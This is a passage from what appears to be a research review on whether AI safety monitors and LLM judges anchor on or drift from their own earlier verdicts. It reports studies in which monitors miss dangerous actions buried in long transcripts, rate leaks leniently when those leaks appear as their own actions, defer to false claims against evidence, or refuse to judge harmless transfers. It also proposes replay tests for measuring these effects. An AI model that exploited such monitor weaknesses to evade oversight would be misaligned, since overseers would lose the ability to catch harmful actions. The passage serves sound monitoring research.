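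*Efficient Dialogue State Tracking by Selectively Overwriting Memory* (2019) measured the effect of this mismatch. Its tracker got the whole list right 81.0% of the time when given the correct previous list, and 53.0% of the time when given its own. The error rate was about 2.5 times as high in the closed-loop test as in the open-loop test.

If the fresh error rate is 19% and the overall error rate has settled at 47%, the two-state model gives an error persistence of roughly 79%. The real figure is probably higher, because conversations are short and start without any errors.

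Most of this may be one mistake counted several times, though. If the tracker records "south" instead of "north" in the second message, its list is wrong until somebody corrects that entry, even if it handles every later message perfectly. *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (2022) found that after a wrong prediction, the score usually stays at zero for the rest of the conversation. *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking* (2022) adds that a single mistake in the reference answers can have the same effect. The figures therefore show that errors persist, but not that reading an error makes the tracker worse at handling new information. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each update separately.

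Trackers also have some tendency to leave old entries unchanged. *MoNET* (2022) calls this state momentum and tries to reduce it by putting errors into the previous lists during training. *Rethinking Dialogue State Tracking with Reasoning* (2020) instead trains its tracker on a mixture of correct lists and lists the tracker produced. *Diable* (2023) reports that over 60% of its tracker's mistakes came from overlooking a detail or recording it wrongly. A tracker has to reread the old messages to find a detail it overlooked.

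### What is different about a monitor

These systems vary in how much of their own output they read and how much they learn from outside:

| Task | Own output in the input | New outside information at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a text | Everything after the prompt | None |
| Keeping a running total | One number per turn | One word to look up |
| Solving a problem from a draft | Sometimes a full worked solution | None |
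| Tracking a dialogue | A list of details | A user message |
| Monitoring an agent | Earlier verdicts, sometimes with reasons | The agent's next action and often its results |

Drift should be weaker in a monitor that answers "safe" or "unsafe" than in text generation, for two reasons. The monitor writes very little, so after 200 verdicts its own output may be a few hundred words in a transcript of many thousands, whereas a model continuing a text soon reads mostly its own writing. The monitor also receives new evidence at every step, which it cannot influence if it is passive.

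When a model keeps a running total or a list of booking details, each output has to include the earlier ones, so an old mistake carries over even if the model makes no new mistakes. Mistakes carry over in the same way when a monitor keeps a running score or summary. But when a monitor reads a list of separate verdicts, a wrong verdict causes a second mistake only if it influences the monitor's judgment.

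A monitor's history will usually contain few errors. At the 0.4% false alarm rate that Anthropic reported, 200 verdicts on harmless actions would include about one mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested histories in which up to 100% of the answers were wrong. A single mistake is unlikely to make a model imitate a careless judge. A bigger danger may be that, after a long run of correct "safe" verdicts, the model keeps answering "safe" when an action is harmful.

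These differences protect Codex's reviewer less, because its history contains a written rationale and a list of evidence for each earlier review. These resemble the drafts in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues more than a one-word label does. The resemblance is closest when an agent retries a denied action, since the reviewer then judges almost the same request again with its earlier reasoning in its history.

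## Does an earlier verdict change a language model's next verdict?

An earlier verdict often changes a language model's next one, even when it contains no useful information. Researchers call it anchoring when an earlier score or label influences a judgment that should not depend on it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on judges, language models that grade or check other models' work. None of the experiments gave a dedicated safety monitor its own past verdicts on an agent's earlier actions, so the results apply to a monitor like Codex's reviewer only by inference.

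### A random score in the prompt

Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models grade 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers of moderate to good quality. Each text stayed the same throughout, and only the information about its history changed:

- no history
- a note that the text was a revision
- the note, an attempt number and a score from a supposed earlier evaluation

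The researchers drew the earlier score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it was unrelated to the text's quality. They made 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 returned a usable score. The table compares results with the full history and with no history.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
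| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw the history. The change for Llama 3.1 8B was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect was much weaker for code reviews (−0.05 on average) than for the other kinds of text (about −0.3). This is mildly reassuring for monitors of coding agents, although the code results varied a lot between models.

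The value of the earlier score sometimes mattered less than its presence. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 with no history to 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the full history. An earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. The judge may have taken any score below 4 as a sign that someone had already rejected the text. But on one of the summaries, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each additional point in the earlier score.

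The experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the score itself, because the full history also added an attempt number and changed the layout. Judges can be sensitive to such details. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested five judges and found that writing the possible grades as Roman numerals changed between 16% and 52% of the scores, depending on the judge and the dataset. A layout change alone probably wouldn't lower nearly every judge's scores, but the attempt number might, since a text on its third attempt has presumably failed twice. Kapetanovic and colleagues say that separating these effects would require a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in it.

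### Wrong labels on real messages

Their other experiment is closer to monitoring because the judge had to choose a label. It used 441 messages from a company's compliance system. A person had labelled each message compliant, drifting or prohibited, and the company's original classifier had labelled 222 wrongly and 219 correctly. Kapetanovic and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 judge all 441 again.

On the 222 messages that the classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6% of the time when shown no earlier label and 11.3% of the time when shown the classifier's wrong label. For the other 219 messages, the researchers planted a wrong label, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the planted label on 17 of the 167 messages it had labeled correctly without one, or about 10%.

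These figures also show how much apparent drift can come from difficult items. Without seeing an earlier label, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 78% of the messages that the classifier had labeled incorrectly and on 24% of those it had labeled correctly. Anchoring can't explain that gap, and showing GPT-4.1 the wrong label raised its error rate by only eight to ten points.

### Judges that can check the evidence

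Being told of an earlier verdict can change a judge's verdict even when the judge has tools to check the facts for itself. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files after an agent had finished a task. They added one sentence to the judge's instructions, saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict from the one the judge gave on its own. This false claim overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks.

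The judges often found the right evidence and then ignored it. In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there but failed the agent, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." A panel of three models classified the overturned verdicts and found this pattern in 67% to 75% of those from the two Claude judges. The two open-weight judges more often invented evidence or stopped checking too early.

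The Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often in longer investigations. This may be partly because difficult cases take longer and are easier to get wrong. The open-weight judges made fewer changes in longer investigations.

Two results from the experiment suggest that a monitor's own verdicts would have less effect than the expert's. When Brown and colleagues varied the supposed source of the claim, attributing it to an expert had the most effect and attributing it to an earlier language model judge had the least, though the effect was still substantial. The claim's effect also fell by about half when they moved it from the judge's instructions to the record of the agent's work, which is roughly where a monitor would find a message about an action it had blocked earlier.

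On four of the five sets of tasks, the judge changed more correct verdicts after a false claim that the agent had failed than after a false claim that it had succeeded. If monitors behave the same way, a false alarm would spread to later verdicts more easily than a miss. But the pattern reversed on the remaining set, which was software repairs with tests that the judge could run.

### Do warnings help?

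Codex's reminder to its reviewer is an attempt to limit this kind of influence with an instruction. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a stronger one, which told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores and other metadata. They also tried telling it to reason step by step. On the compliance messages, the results were:

| Instruction | Accuracy on 219 messages, no label → planted wrong label | Corrections on 222 messages, no label → classifier's wrong label |
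|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% → 68.5% | 21.6% → 11.3% |
| Disregard earlier scores | 74.4% → 74.4% | 29.7% → 22.5% |
| Reason step by step | 68.0% → 62.6% | 36.9% → 22.5% |

The warning stopped the planted label from lowering accuracy on the 219 messages. On the other 222, the wrong label still reduced the number of corrections, but GPT-4.1 made twice as many with the warning as without it. Step-by-step reasoning helped on the messages the classifier had got wrong and hurt on the rest.

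When GPT-4.1 graded one of the summaries, neither the warning nor the instruction to reason step by step stopped the history from lowering the score. The history lowered it by 0.43 points without an instruction, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning. With the warning, the new score no longer rose and fell with the earlier one, so a developer who checked only for that relationship would wrongly conclude that the warning had removed the history's effect.

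Brown and colleagues found that a warning can also make a judge ignore useful information. They told Claude Sonnet 4.6 that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. Without the warning, a false claim overturned 18% of its correct verdicts, and a true claim fixed 30% of its wrong ones. With the warning, these figures fell to 5% and 12%. Not all the lost corrections were valuable, since the judge had investigated more carefully in only about a third of the corrections it made without the warning.

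Other measures helped less. A checklist that made the judge cite evidence for each requirement lowered the share of correct verdicts that were overturned only from 18% to 16%. Brown and colleagues expect that even the better results overstate the benefit, because they wrote the warning knowing what kind of false claim the judge would face.

### When the next question is different

In all these experiments, the judge reconsidered an item that somebody had supposedly judged before, but a monitor usually has a verdict on one action and must judge another. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) comes closer to the monitor's situation by testing whether a model's answer to one question affects its answer to a different one.

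Armstrong wrote yes-or-no questions about 120 subjects, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" He placed either "Yes" or "No" in the conversation as the model's own answer to the first question, then asked the second. Everything else was identical, so any difference in the second answer must come from that one word. He repeated this for 3,600 ordered pairs of questions in 22 open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 73 billion parameters.

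He measured the influence of the earlier answer, which he calls coupling, with log-odds:

$$\ell = \log\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})}, \qquad \kappa(q_1, q_2) = \ell(q_2 \mid \text{Yes to } q_1) - \ell(q_2 \mid \text{No to } q_1).$$

$\kappa$ is zero if the earlier answer makes no difference, and about 1 if it moves the chance of a second "Yes" from 38% to 62%. On average, changing the first answer moved the probability of "Yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the other, Qwen3-0.6B.

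Armstrong then looked for the trace that the first answer leaves inside the model. At each layer, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers, $h$. Subtracting the list for "No" from the list for "Yes" gives what he calls the commitment direction of a question:

$$d_q = h(\text{Yes};\, q) - h(\text{No};\, q).$$

Two questions with similar directions tended to influence each other in a predictable way. (The rank correlation between similarity and coupling was between 0.43 and 0.85, depending on the model.) The directions also had a large part in common. Averaging them over many questions and scaling the result to length one gives a shared direction, $g$, and Armstrong could largely remove the influence of the first answer by holding each representation's component along $g$ at a fixed value $m$:

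$$h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot g - m)\,g.$$

He took $m$ from ordinary text and applied the change across a range of layers. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while the same change with a random direction left most of it.

A developer with access to a monitor's weights could try this instead of a warning, but it has side effects. In Gemma 2 27B, it raised perplexity on ordinary text by a factor of about 15. Leaving the first token of the input unchanged kept the increase to 1.3% or less in 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models.

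Even then, the change could affect answers to questions asked on their own. Of the 19 models, 16 gave the same answer as before to at least 90% of these questions, but Qwen3-4B did so for only 66% and Qwen3-1.7B for only 60%. The shared direction therefore seems to contain some of a model's general tendency to say yes or no. Removing it from a monitor could change how often the monitor answers "unsafe", and so its miss and false alarm rates, even in the first judgment of a session. Armstrong recommends against using the method in a product without testing it on the task.

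His experiment shows that one word in a model's earlier answer can affect its next answer, even when nobody asks the model to be consistent. It does not measure errors, because many of the questions are matters of opinion. It also uses different questions about one subject, whereas a monitor answers the same question about a series of actions.

### When the pull reverses

In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely (a negative coupling) for more than half of the question pairs. Some of this is consistency. For example, someone who calls chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby.

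But the meaning of the questions can't explain all of it. When Armstrong told Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, 12% of the pairs had a positive coupling, compared with 81% when he told it to answer as a helpful assistant. A developer who rewrites a monitor's instructions might therefore unintentionally reverse the effect of its earlier verdicts.

People who make many decisions in a row can also become less likely to repeat their last one. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found this among asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. The researchers think the most likely reason is that people underestimate how often streaks occur by chance, but they could not rule out that each case looks different beside the one before it. *What's Next, Heads or Tails?*, Chicago Booth's account of the research,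 reports that umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one, and that the effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone. Asylum judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum after granting the last two requests than after denying the last two.

If a monitor tended to give the opposite of its last verdict, missing one harmful action would make it more likely to catch the next. But since most actions are harmless, its last verdict would usually be a correct "safe", and the same tendency would cause more false alarms. Developers would need to measure whether a monitor tends to repeat its last verdict or give the opposite one before deciding how to correct for it.

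### Monitors that judge their own actions

It may also matter whether a model produced the earlier output itself. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied language models that monitor their own actions, for example by reviewing code they have just written. They tested ten models on coding and computer-use tasks, and compared the ratings a model gave when it saw the same action in different places:

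- in a new conversation, as part of the user's message
- in the model's own previous message, with the user then asking for a rating
- in the same message as the rating

The models were generally more lenient when the action appeared in one of their own messages. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated code patches that passed their tests from patches that failed, using AUROC, the chance that a monitor rates a random correct patch above a random incorrect one. AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous message, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same message. Ratings rose more for incorrect patches than for correct ones, so subtracting a constant from every score could not fix the problem.

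The effect on safety judgments could be large. In one setting, monitors became five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer did not consistently help.

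Telling a model that it had written the code did not have this effect. When the code was in the user's message, average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model as the author, named another model or named nobody. The position of the code in the conversation mattered more. Its actual author also mattered, because the bias was usually much weaker when the researchers placed another model's work in the monitor's own message, although in one of the computer-use tests it appeared even with actions that the model had not produced.

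Khullar and colleagues warn that tests on fixed examples can make a monitor look better than it is. With patches from another model, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both formats that had caused trouble. A developer who tested only on such patches would see no problem and might set an approval threshold that let through too many of the model's own mistakes. Khullar and colleagues recommend judging the action in a new conversation, which avoids most of the bias but prevents the monitor from reusing the agent's computation.

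Codex's reviewer does not have this exact problem, because a different agent wrote the actions it judges. But its session contains its earlier reviews as its own messages. If models are also lenient toward their own past verdicts, a reviewer would be slower to abandon a wrong approval it wrote than one a tester planted. Experiments with planted verdicts, including Armstrong's, would then underestimate the effect. This is a guess, because Khullar and colleagues studied ratings of actions rather than verdicts and did not test long sessions.

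### What shifts of this size would do to a monitor

We can use the two-state model to roughly estimate how much these shifts would matter if each verdict affected the next. For the compliance messages, we can set the fresh error rate $a$ to GPT-4.1's error rate without a label, and the error persistence $b$ to its error rate with a wrong label.

To calculate $a$ and $b$ from Brown and colleagues' results, suppose that Sonnet is wrong 5% of the time when it sees no earlier verdict. A correct earlier verdict fixes 30% of those errors, so $a$, the error rate after a correct verdict, is 3.5%. A wrong earlier verdict overturns 18% of the judgments that would have been right, so $b$, the error rate after a wrong verdict, is 5% + 0.18 × 95%, or about 22%.

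| Case | $a$ | $b$ | Long-run error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 219 compliance messages | 23.7% | 31.5% | 25.7% |
| The same, with a warning | 25.6% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| 222 harder compliance messages | 78.4% | 88.7% | 87.4% |
| Sonnet with tools | 3.5% | 22.1% | 4.3% |
| The same, with a warning | 4.4% | 9.8% | 4.6% |

On the 219 messages, anchoring would raise the long-run error rate by only two percentage points, from 23.7% to 25.7%. The effect of a single error would fall below one percentage point after two more verdicts. None of these cases resembles the monitor with a $b$ of 0.98, which rarely recovers from a mistake.

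Sonnet would drift, because an error makes its next verdict about six times as likely to be wrong, but its overall error rate would still be lower than the 5% of a stateless monitor. The warning greatly reduces $b$ but makes the overall result slightly worse, because it also reduces the benefit of correct verdicts.

A real monitor would probably get less of this benefit. A correct verdict on one action doesn't establish whether the next action is safe, so it helps less than a correct verdict on the same item. If correct earlier verdicts fixed no errors, $a$ would be 5% and the long-run error rate would be 6%. When a monitor does judge the same evidence again, its earlier verdict is likely to contain the same mistake as its current one, whereas Brown and colleagues always supplied a verdict that disagreed with the judge's own.

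The numbers in the table are not true values of $a$ and $b$ for a monitor. Kapetanovic and colleagues never showed GPT-4.1 a correct earlier label, so $a$ had to come from judgments made with no label. They also chose the wrong labels for the 219 messages at random. A monitor's own mistakes would be more plausible, and a written rationale might make them even more convincing. Each judge was also given only one earlier verdict on one item, while Codex's reviewer can have dozens in its history, on many different actions. The effect might be much smaller than it was here if one wrong label appears among many correct ones, or much larger after a long run of wrong approvals.

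## Do monitors get worse over long transcripts, and are their own verdicts the cause?

Many monitors get worse as transcripts get longer, either missing more harmful actions or no longer telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones. The monitors in these studies did not read their own earlier verdicts, so those verdicts cannot explain the decline. No published study appears to have compared how a monitor performs on the same transcripts when given its own earlier verdicts, correct verdicts, or no verdicts, so we don't know whether monitors that read their own verdicts decline faster than those that don't.

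### One verdict on a long transcript

A coding agent's transcript often exceeds 500,000 tokens, while tests of monitors rarely go beyond 100,000. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger asked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 whether a transcript contained a dangerous action, such as disabling a firewall. The models missed subtle actions 2 to 30 times more often when the actions followed 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than when they occurred on their own. Newer models have replaced all three and may do better.

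Dangerous actions were hardest to find in the middle of a transcript. With 500,000 tokens before the action and 100,000 after it, a model that didn't reason before answering caught only 5% of them. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did much better. Reminders after every tool call to look for malicious actions helped with obvious attacks, but not with subtle ones with 300,000 harmless tokens on either side.

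Martin and Roger also had the monitor judge a transcript at several points, reading it from the start each time. More frequent judging caught more attacks, because the monitor could see each one while it was still recent. The monitor kept nothing between judgments, so this benefit came without any risk of drift. A gate gets part of this benefit automatically, since it judges each action as the agent proposes it.

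Monitors could miss more harm in long transcripts because of the length itself, or because the harmful part becomes a smaller share of the text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested both explanations on 15 guard models, counting strict and loose settings of the same model separately. When harmful passages were hidden in Wikipedia text, the share that the guards caught fell from 76% to 25% as the input grew from about 250 to 32,000 words. When copies of the harmful passage replaced the Wikipedia text, the share fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the decline therefore came from the harmful part becoming a smaller share of the text. The guards classified prompts and responses rather than an agent's actions, and they gave one verdict on each text, so the study did not test whether a monitor's earlier verdicts affect its later ones.

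An operator reading logs could easily mistake dilution for drift, because the harmless activity and the monitor's list of "safe" verdicts both grow as a session goes on. If the monitor misses more harmful actions late in the session, either could be the cause.

Long transcripts can also make a monitor suspicious of harmless behaviour. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated task in which an agent reads a user's emails and pays her friends what she owes them. In the malicious versions, the agent might pay a misspelt address or split a forbidden transfer into smaller ones. Monitors scored each transcript from 1 to 5 for suspicion. Beyond 30,000 tokens, they gave higher scores to harmless transcripts than to malicious ones. Above 50,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average scores for the two kinds were almost the same.

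The reversal is less certain than the loss of discrimination. Yang and colleagues generated 20 transcripts for each combination of length and attack position. If scores vary by about one point around their average, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of 20 is about 0.6 points, so a small negative difference could be chance. Some failures also had little to do with length. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge at least 80% of the split transfers at every length, apparently because it mistook the question for a request to help with money laundering. The standard monitors read each transcript once and saw no earlier verdicts. Extracting the relevant facts before judging them restored most of the difference in scores.

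Other monitors stay accurate over long transcripts. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) gave seven models two runs of the same request and told them to block the response if it depended on another customer's private data. As sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, two models lost up to 39 percentage points of balanced accuracy (the average of the share of harmful items caught and the share of harmless items passed). The other five stayed level or improved by up to nine points. The average across models declined smoothly, although no individual model did. Xu asked for one verdict per session, so these models did not condition on their own earlier verdicts either. The task was also easier than open-ended monitoring because it specified exactly which value to compare.

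Xu's results suggest that developers should test their own monitor on transcripts as long as those it will process in use, since an average over other models could overstate or understate how much theirs worsens with length.

### A verdict at every step

Judging at every step adds a different difficulty, because the monitor must decide before it sees what comes next. Yeadon and colleagues compared judging physics solutions step by step with judging them whole. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.614 step by step and 0.637 for whole solutions. The difference is small, and the step-by-step average falls within the 95% interval for the whole-solution figure (0.605 to 0.666).

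The loss came from a rise in the average miss rate, from 38% to 42%. The balanced accuracy implies that the monitors flagged about 35% of the sound solutions either way. When judging step by step, the monitor could not see the later steps, where a strange final answer might have exposed an earlier mistake. The miss rate rose even though a flag on any step counted as a flag on the solution, which might be expected to lower it.

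The monitors did not see their previous verdicts. The instruction to assume that someone had already checked the earlier steps may have had a similar effect to a history of "safe" verdicts, but Yeadon and colleagues did not test the monitors without it. They also note that the comparison changes several things at once, including how much the monitor sees and how many decisions it makes.

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tested whether recent history helps a monitor judge each of an agent's actions. Claude Haiku judged each action either alone or with the three before it.

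| What the judge saw | Violating transcripts caught | Safe transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Current action | 20 of 38 (52.6%) | 13 of 34 (38.2%) |
| Current action and three recent ones | 22 of 38 (57.9%) | 16 of 34 (47.1%) |

Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that the history made the judge more alarmed but no better at telling safe transcripts from unsafe ones. The numbers fit that reading, but the difference is only two more detections and three more false alarms. The labels are also imperfect, because the labelling rules considered which tools and files the agent used but not what it wrote. An email from which the agent had properly removed the private data could still count as a violation. In any case, the history consisted of the agent's actions, not the judge's verdicts on them.

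Monitors that judge every step commonly leave their earlier verdicts out of their input. *StepSafe* (2026) describes a gate that can let an action continue, ask the user a question or stop the agent. Its input is the task, the access policy, a limited view of the agent's earlier records and the proposed action. The monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) checks a model's reasoning one step at a time and rereads all the preceding steps, but the context the paper describes does not include the monitor's own verdicts. Results from such monitors can show how hard it is to judge an unfinished transcript, but they can show whether one wrong verdict leads to another only where a gate's decisions change what the agent does.

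### Monitors that reread their own verdict

Another part of the physics experiment comes closer to the missing comparison. Yeadon and colleagues had monitors judge each solution without the correct final answer, then showed them their own verdict and the answer and let them revise. In a separate condition, the monitors had the answer from the start and no earlier verdict.

| What the monitor saw | Flawed solutions caught | Sound solutions flagged |
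|---|---|---|
| Solution | 61.9% | 34.5% |
| Solution and correct answer | 83.6% | 24.3% |
| Solution, its own earlier verdict and correct answer | 86.1% | 29.5% |

The monitors caught slightly more flawed solutions when they saw their own verdict, whereas repeating their earlier misses should have made them catch fewer. They also flagged about five percentage points more of the sound solutions, which is consistent with some of their earlier false alarms persisting. But the prompts differed in other ways. The request to revise included a warning that the first mistake might not be where the monitor had placed it, which could have encouraged the monitors to flag more.

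The monitors corrected a miss far more often when the new evidence contradicted the solution. After seeing the correct answer, they flagged 93.8% of the solutions they had previously passed that had a wrong answer. They flagged only 18.0% of those that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, where the revealed answer did not contradict anything in the solution. In the salary example, the email to the supplier is strong new evidence, so a monitor might overturn its earlier "safe" when it sees the email. It would have much less reason to do so while the agent was writing the report.

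Yeadon and colleagues also asked monitors to reconsider their own verdict without new information. They use the results only as a baseline for the effect of revealing the answer, and don't compare them with a fresh judgment or a corrected verdict. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) similarly tests language models that choose the better of two responses, comparing a judge's original choice with its choice after a neutral follow-up and after a challenge. In both experiments, the model reconsiders the same item, whereas a monitor that carries its verdicts forward usually judges a new action.

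### A replay test for carried verdicts

A developer could settle the question for a particular monitor by replaying recorded transcripts and changing only the earlier verdicts in its input. Four versions are needed:

| Earlier verdicts in the input | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| None | How well the monitor judges from the transcript alone |
| Correct ones | Whether an accurate history helps, compared with none |
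| The monitor's own | The total cost of its mistakes, compared with correct ones |
| Its own, with one changed from right to wrong | The effect of a single mistake, compared with its own unchanged |

Sinha and colleagues used the same approach when they rewrote a model's earlier answers to separate the effect of errors from the effect of length. *DailySafe* (2026) also changed a single item in a safety test, although it tested assistants rather than monitors. In 60 pairs of conversations, the researchers edited one earlier user message and left the final request, images and assistant replies unchanged. In one pair, a driver asked about a garage with a clearance of 2.10 metres, and the vehicle was either 2.26 or 2.00 metres high. When the edit removed the danger, 70% to 83% of the assistants' interventions, depending on the model, changed to letting the user proceed. A high rate was desirable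 because the edit changed the facts. If only a monitor's earlier verdict is changed, the facts stay the same, so the ideal rate would be close to zero.

The developer can estimate the fresh error rate $a$ and error persistence $b$ by having the monitor make the same judgment twice, once after a correct verdict and once after that verdict has been changed to a wrong one. Because the transcript is otherwise identical, a difficult session can't make $b$ look larger than $a$. The developer should estimate both rates separately for harmful and harmless actions, since misses and false alarms may persist to different degrees.

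Measuring recovery time requires changing a correct verdict to a wrong one and tracking the verdicts that follow. In the two-state model, with $a$ at 2% and $b$ at 50%, the change raises the error rate by 48, 23 and 11 percentage points at the next three verdicts. With $b$ at 90%, the difference takes about 18 verdicts to fall to 10 points. If the difference levels off above zero, the monitor is probably still reading the old mistake directly, and the two-state model does not describe its behavior.

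To measure misses, the developer also needs a harmful action at the step being measured. The best design keeps that action in place and changes a verdict 1, 5 or 20 steps before it. Moving the action later would also lengthen the transcript, so the result could reflect dilution rather than the changed verdict.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) shows that an agent can get worse over a long task without being misled by its earlier answers, and the same may be true of a monitor. Mittal gave agents the same sequences of operations in three forms: one at a time with the full history, one at a time with a shortened history, or all in one prompt. Success fell fastest with the shortened history. It fell at about the same rate with a single prompt as with the full history, although agents given a single prompt had no answers from previous turns to read.

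Several details could spoil the replay test:

- The correct verdicts must rely only on what the monitor could have known at the time. If a person labels the copying of the salary table after reading about the email, the label gives away what happens next.
- Verdicts add text to the input. The version without them should contain neutral notes of similar length, such as "action 2: reviewed".
- A changed verdict needs a matching rationale if the monitor normally writes one. The developer could run the monitor repeatedly on the same action until it produces the wrong verdict itself, which would also keep the mistake in the monitor's own words.
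- The history should not sound more authoritative than it does in use. When Yeadon and colleagues labelled a flawed solution's wrong answer "known correct", monitors flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when they received the true answer.

A replay treats the monitor as an observer. If the monitor can block actions, changing "approved" to "denied" would contradict a transcript in which the action ran. The developer can change the verdict to "flagged" instead, but needs live runs to measure how the agent reacts to a block.

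### How many harmful cases the test needs

Small test sets can easily miss a moderate effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, each version of the test needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

harmful cases. For miss rates of 10% and 15%, this comes to about 680. Anthropic's set of real overeager actions has 52, because each case requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to record and label it. With so few cases, the plausible range for the classifier's miss rate, roughly 9% to 30%, includes both 10% and 15%.

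Using the same transcripts in every version reduces the number needed, because the developer can look only at the verdicts that change. Suppose the monitor catches 6% of harmful actions only with a correct history, and 1% only with its own. Its own history still raises the miss rate by five points, but about 220 transcripts are enough to detect the rise. If more verdicts change in both directions, say 10% and 5%, the number rises to about 470. Running each transcript several times reduces random variation, but it does not replace adding transcripts of different attacks.

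Changing one verdict is even more efficient. In sessions where the monitor has made no mistake, its own history is identical to the correct one, so these sessions shrink the measured difference. Suppose 20% of sessions contain an earlier mistake, which raises the miss rate in them from 10% to 35%. The overall miss rate then rises only to 15%. If the developer instead plants a mistake in every session, the miss rate rises by the full 25 points, and the formula gives about 40 cases for each version. A set of 52 cases could therefore detect strong drift, though it is too small to measure the ordinary miss rate precisely.

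Waiting for natural mistakes would take much longer, because at a miss rate of 17%, a developer would need about 4,000 sessions with two harmful actions each to collect 680 judgments that follow a miss. Synthetic attacks are easier to obtain, but results from them may not apply to real ones. Anthropic's classifier missed a much smaller share of synthetic attempts to steal data than of real overeager actions.

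False alarms are easier to study because harmless actions are plentiful. Distinguishing a false alarm rate of 0.4% from one of 0.8% takes about 5,800 harmless actions for each version, fewer than the 10,000 in Anthropic's sample of real traffic. But even 10,000 actions would contain only about 40 false alarms at the lower rate. If half of these led to another, the estimate of $b$ would range from about 35% to 65%. That range is narrow enough to show that false alarms persist, but too wide to predict how long a run of them would last.

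## What happens when a monitor is retrained on its own verdicts?

When a monitor's verdicts become training labels for its next version, a mistake can outlast the session where it occurred. (Training on a monitor's histories with true labels is a different technique, because the old verdicts are then inputs, not labels.) No published study appears to have followed a safety monitor through several rounds of retraining on its own verdicts. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, small arithmetic models and a mathematical model of policing.

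### How a mistake becomes a label

A developer might retrain a monitor like this:

1. The monitor labels a month of traffic.
2. The developer discards the verdicts that the monitor was unsure about.
3. The developer trains a new version on the rest, treating them as correct.
4. The new version replaces the old one and labels the next month's traffic.

Suppose a monitor reviews 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, with the error rates Anthropic first reported for its complete classifier (17% misses and 0.4% false alarms). The effect of the confidence filter in this table is invented.

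| Action and label | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, labelled unsafe | 83 | 70 |
| Harmful, labelled safe | 17 | 10 |
| Harmless, labelled unsafe | 40 | 20 |
| Harmless, labelled safe | 9,860 | 9,700 |

After filtering, 99.7% of the labels are correct, so a developer who spot-checks them would find hardly any errors. But 10 of the 80 remaining harmful actions are labeled "safe", and 20 of the 90 "unsafe" labels are wrong. If the monitor confidently judged the copying of the salary table safe, that action is one of those 10.

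A retrained monitor that reproduced these labels exactly would repeat the old mistakes without adding any. Errors grow if it reproduces the labels imperfectly, or if training on its own verdicts makes the monitor more confident in its mistakes, so that more of them pass the filter in the next round.

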